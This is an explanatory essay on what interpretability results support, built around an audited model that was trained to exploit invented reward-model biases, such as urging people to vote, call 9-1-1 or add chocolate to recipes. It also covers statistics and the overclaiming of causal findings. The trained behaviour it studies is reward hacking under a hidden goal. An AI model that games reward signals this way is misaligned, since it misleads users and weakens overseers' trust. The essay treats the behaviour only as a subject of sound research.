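The model with a hidden objective that four teams audited in 2025 is a good case for working out exactly what a result supports. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of the faults of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour answers that tell people to vote, to call 9-1-1 when the subject is law, and to put chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model directly to exploit some of these faults, including those involving voting and chocolate, but not the one involving 9-1-1.

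Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent the faults. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tested between a user and the Assistant, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. These counts are good evidence that the feature is nearly always active in short conversations. They don't show whether it influences what the model writes, which the researchers investigated in three conversations.

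In one of these, a user asked for some top law schools. The model listed five and then advised the user to call 9-1-1 if they ever witnessed a crime. The researchers had the model write the ending 50 times, then 50 more times with this feature and related ones inhibited.

A percentage from 50 samples is only an estimate. A standard way to calculate its uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

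Here p is the observed share, n is the number of samples, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 21 mentions of 9-1-1 in 50 samples, p is 0.42 and the interval runs from 29 to 56 per cent.

| The ending mentions | Normally | 95% interval | With features inhibited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling 9-1-1 | 42% (21 of 50) | 29–56% | 6% (3 of 50) | 2–16% |
| Voting | 56% (28 of 50) | 42–69% | 0% (0 of 50) | up to about 6% |

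Seeing no voting advice in 50 samples is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none in 50 samples would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.058. It is therefore accurate to report that no voting advice appeared in 50 samples, but not that the intervention eliminated it.

The drops are far too large to be chance, but the intervals apply to only one transcript. They give the range of results the researchers would probably get if they sampled the same ending again. Ten thousand samples would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show what the model does when someone asks about divorce law. One sample from each of 50 randomly chosen legal questions would be better evidence that the mechanism is common.

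It is also unclear how much the features contribute without intervention, because the researchers set them to −10 times their normal activity rather than to zero. If the features normally add 1 unit to some later part of the network, the intervention makes them subtract 10, a change of 11 units. Setting them to zero would be a change of 1 unit and might have had a much smaller effect.

The inhibited model's most likely next token also became the marker that opens the user's turn, at 22 per cent, so it often ended its answer there. Perhaps the features encourage closing remarks of any kind. Counting harmless closing remarks, such as "good luck with your applications", would help to test this.

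Another problem is that the researchers chose some of the related features partly because those features promote words about voting, calling 9-1-1 and the other faults. Inhibiting them could remove the advice even if they had nothing to do with pleasing reward models. To check, the researchers could ask the inhibited model directly what to do after witnessing a crime. If it avoids mentioning 9-1-1 there too, the features may promote the words themselves.

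The basic result, that the features affect the ending of this conversation, still holds. Inhibiting them also lowered the probability that the model would add a self-referential verse to a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The claim that they implement a general strategy of pleasing reward models is plausible, given how Marks and colleagues trained the model, but it needs the further tests.

### Chocolate soup

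In the third conversation, a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained the expected pathway from the reward-model features to this answer, but Lindsey and colleagues report that it was "quite weak". Most of the support for the answer came from pathways that didn't involve those features, including one from features for herbs and aromatics. The researchers suggest that direct training had given the model a strong tendency to mention chocolate whenever the subject was food.

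But inhibiting the reward-model features changed the most likely answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". If this had been the only experiment published, readers would probably have concluded that the hidden objective was the main cause.

Removing a minor cause can change a model's answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "chocolate" receives 8 units of support from the cooking habit and 2 from the reward-model features, while "vegetables" receives 9. The model picks chocolate, 10 to 9. Without the reward-model features, which supplied only a fifth of chocolate's support, it would pick vegetables, 9 to 8. Removing the cooking habit would also change the answer, so checking whether the answer changes can't identify the main cause. The researchers would need to compare the sizes of the contributions, preferably over many recipes.

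Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a component doesn't matter because removing it changes little. In the indirect-object circuit, removing the main heads had little effect because backup heads took over. In their *Position* paper on causal claims, Lin and Liu therefore ask authors to state whether they assume that the components they studied account for every causal route to the behaviour. That assumption would have been false for the main heads in this circuit, and readers know this because the researchers described the backup heads.

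### Words that go beyond the measurement

Authors can also overclaim with a single verb. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared wording with evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers, using three levels of claim. Observing that a feature and a behaviour occur together supports a claim of association. Changing the feature and measuring the behaviour supports a claim about an intervention. A counterfactual claim is stronger still, because it concerns what would have happened in one particular case. They classed "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" and "*the* circuit" as counterfactual.

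By this standard, 53.5 per cent of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supported. That figure is uncertain, because a language model made the original classifications, and when seven models repeated the exercise, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The scheme counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". It is also inconsistent, because the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. They warn against treating the result as a measure of how many findings are unreliable. It shows, more modestly, that readers can't tell from the word "encodes" what an experiment measured.

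Papers also define "planning" differently. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation of a future word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text before it to make the word fit. In their example, a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". This representation might cause the model to say "Austin" two words later, but it probably doesn't cause the "is" in between, which is predictable without knowing the capital, so it wouldn't count as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) is stricter and requires the representation to influence *all* the tokens leading up to the planned one, so the same model could count as planning under one definition but not the other.

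Researchers should also take care when naming components. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component can matter to a behaviour and contain readable information about it without having the role its name implies. A head called a "name mover" should move names, but not other words, in new sentences, and researchers should report whether they tested this.

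### What to report

For the law-school conversation, a claim that matches the evidence might be: "In one conversation, setting these features to −10 times their normal activity reduced mentions of 9-1-1 from 21 to 3 in 50 samples." Authors can still say what they think the features do, as long as they label it as an interpretation. To let readers judge how far the result extends, they should also report:

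- how many cases they tried, including those they abandoned, and what they counted as a success;
- how they chose the published examples, and whether they had seen the intervention results when they chose them;
- which rival explanations they considered, and which results would have favoured each one;
- which tests failed, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they activated "unknown name" features at up to 20 times normal strength and still couldn't make Claude decline to name Michael Jordan's sport;
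- what they measured when they use a word such as "planning", "knows" or "encodes", and the models and prompts on which they measured it.
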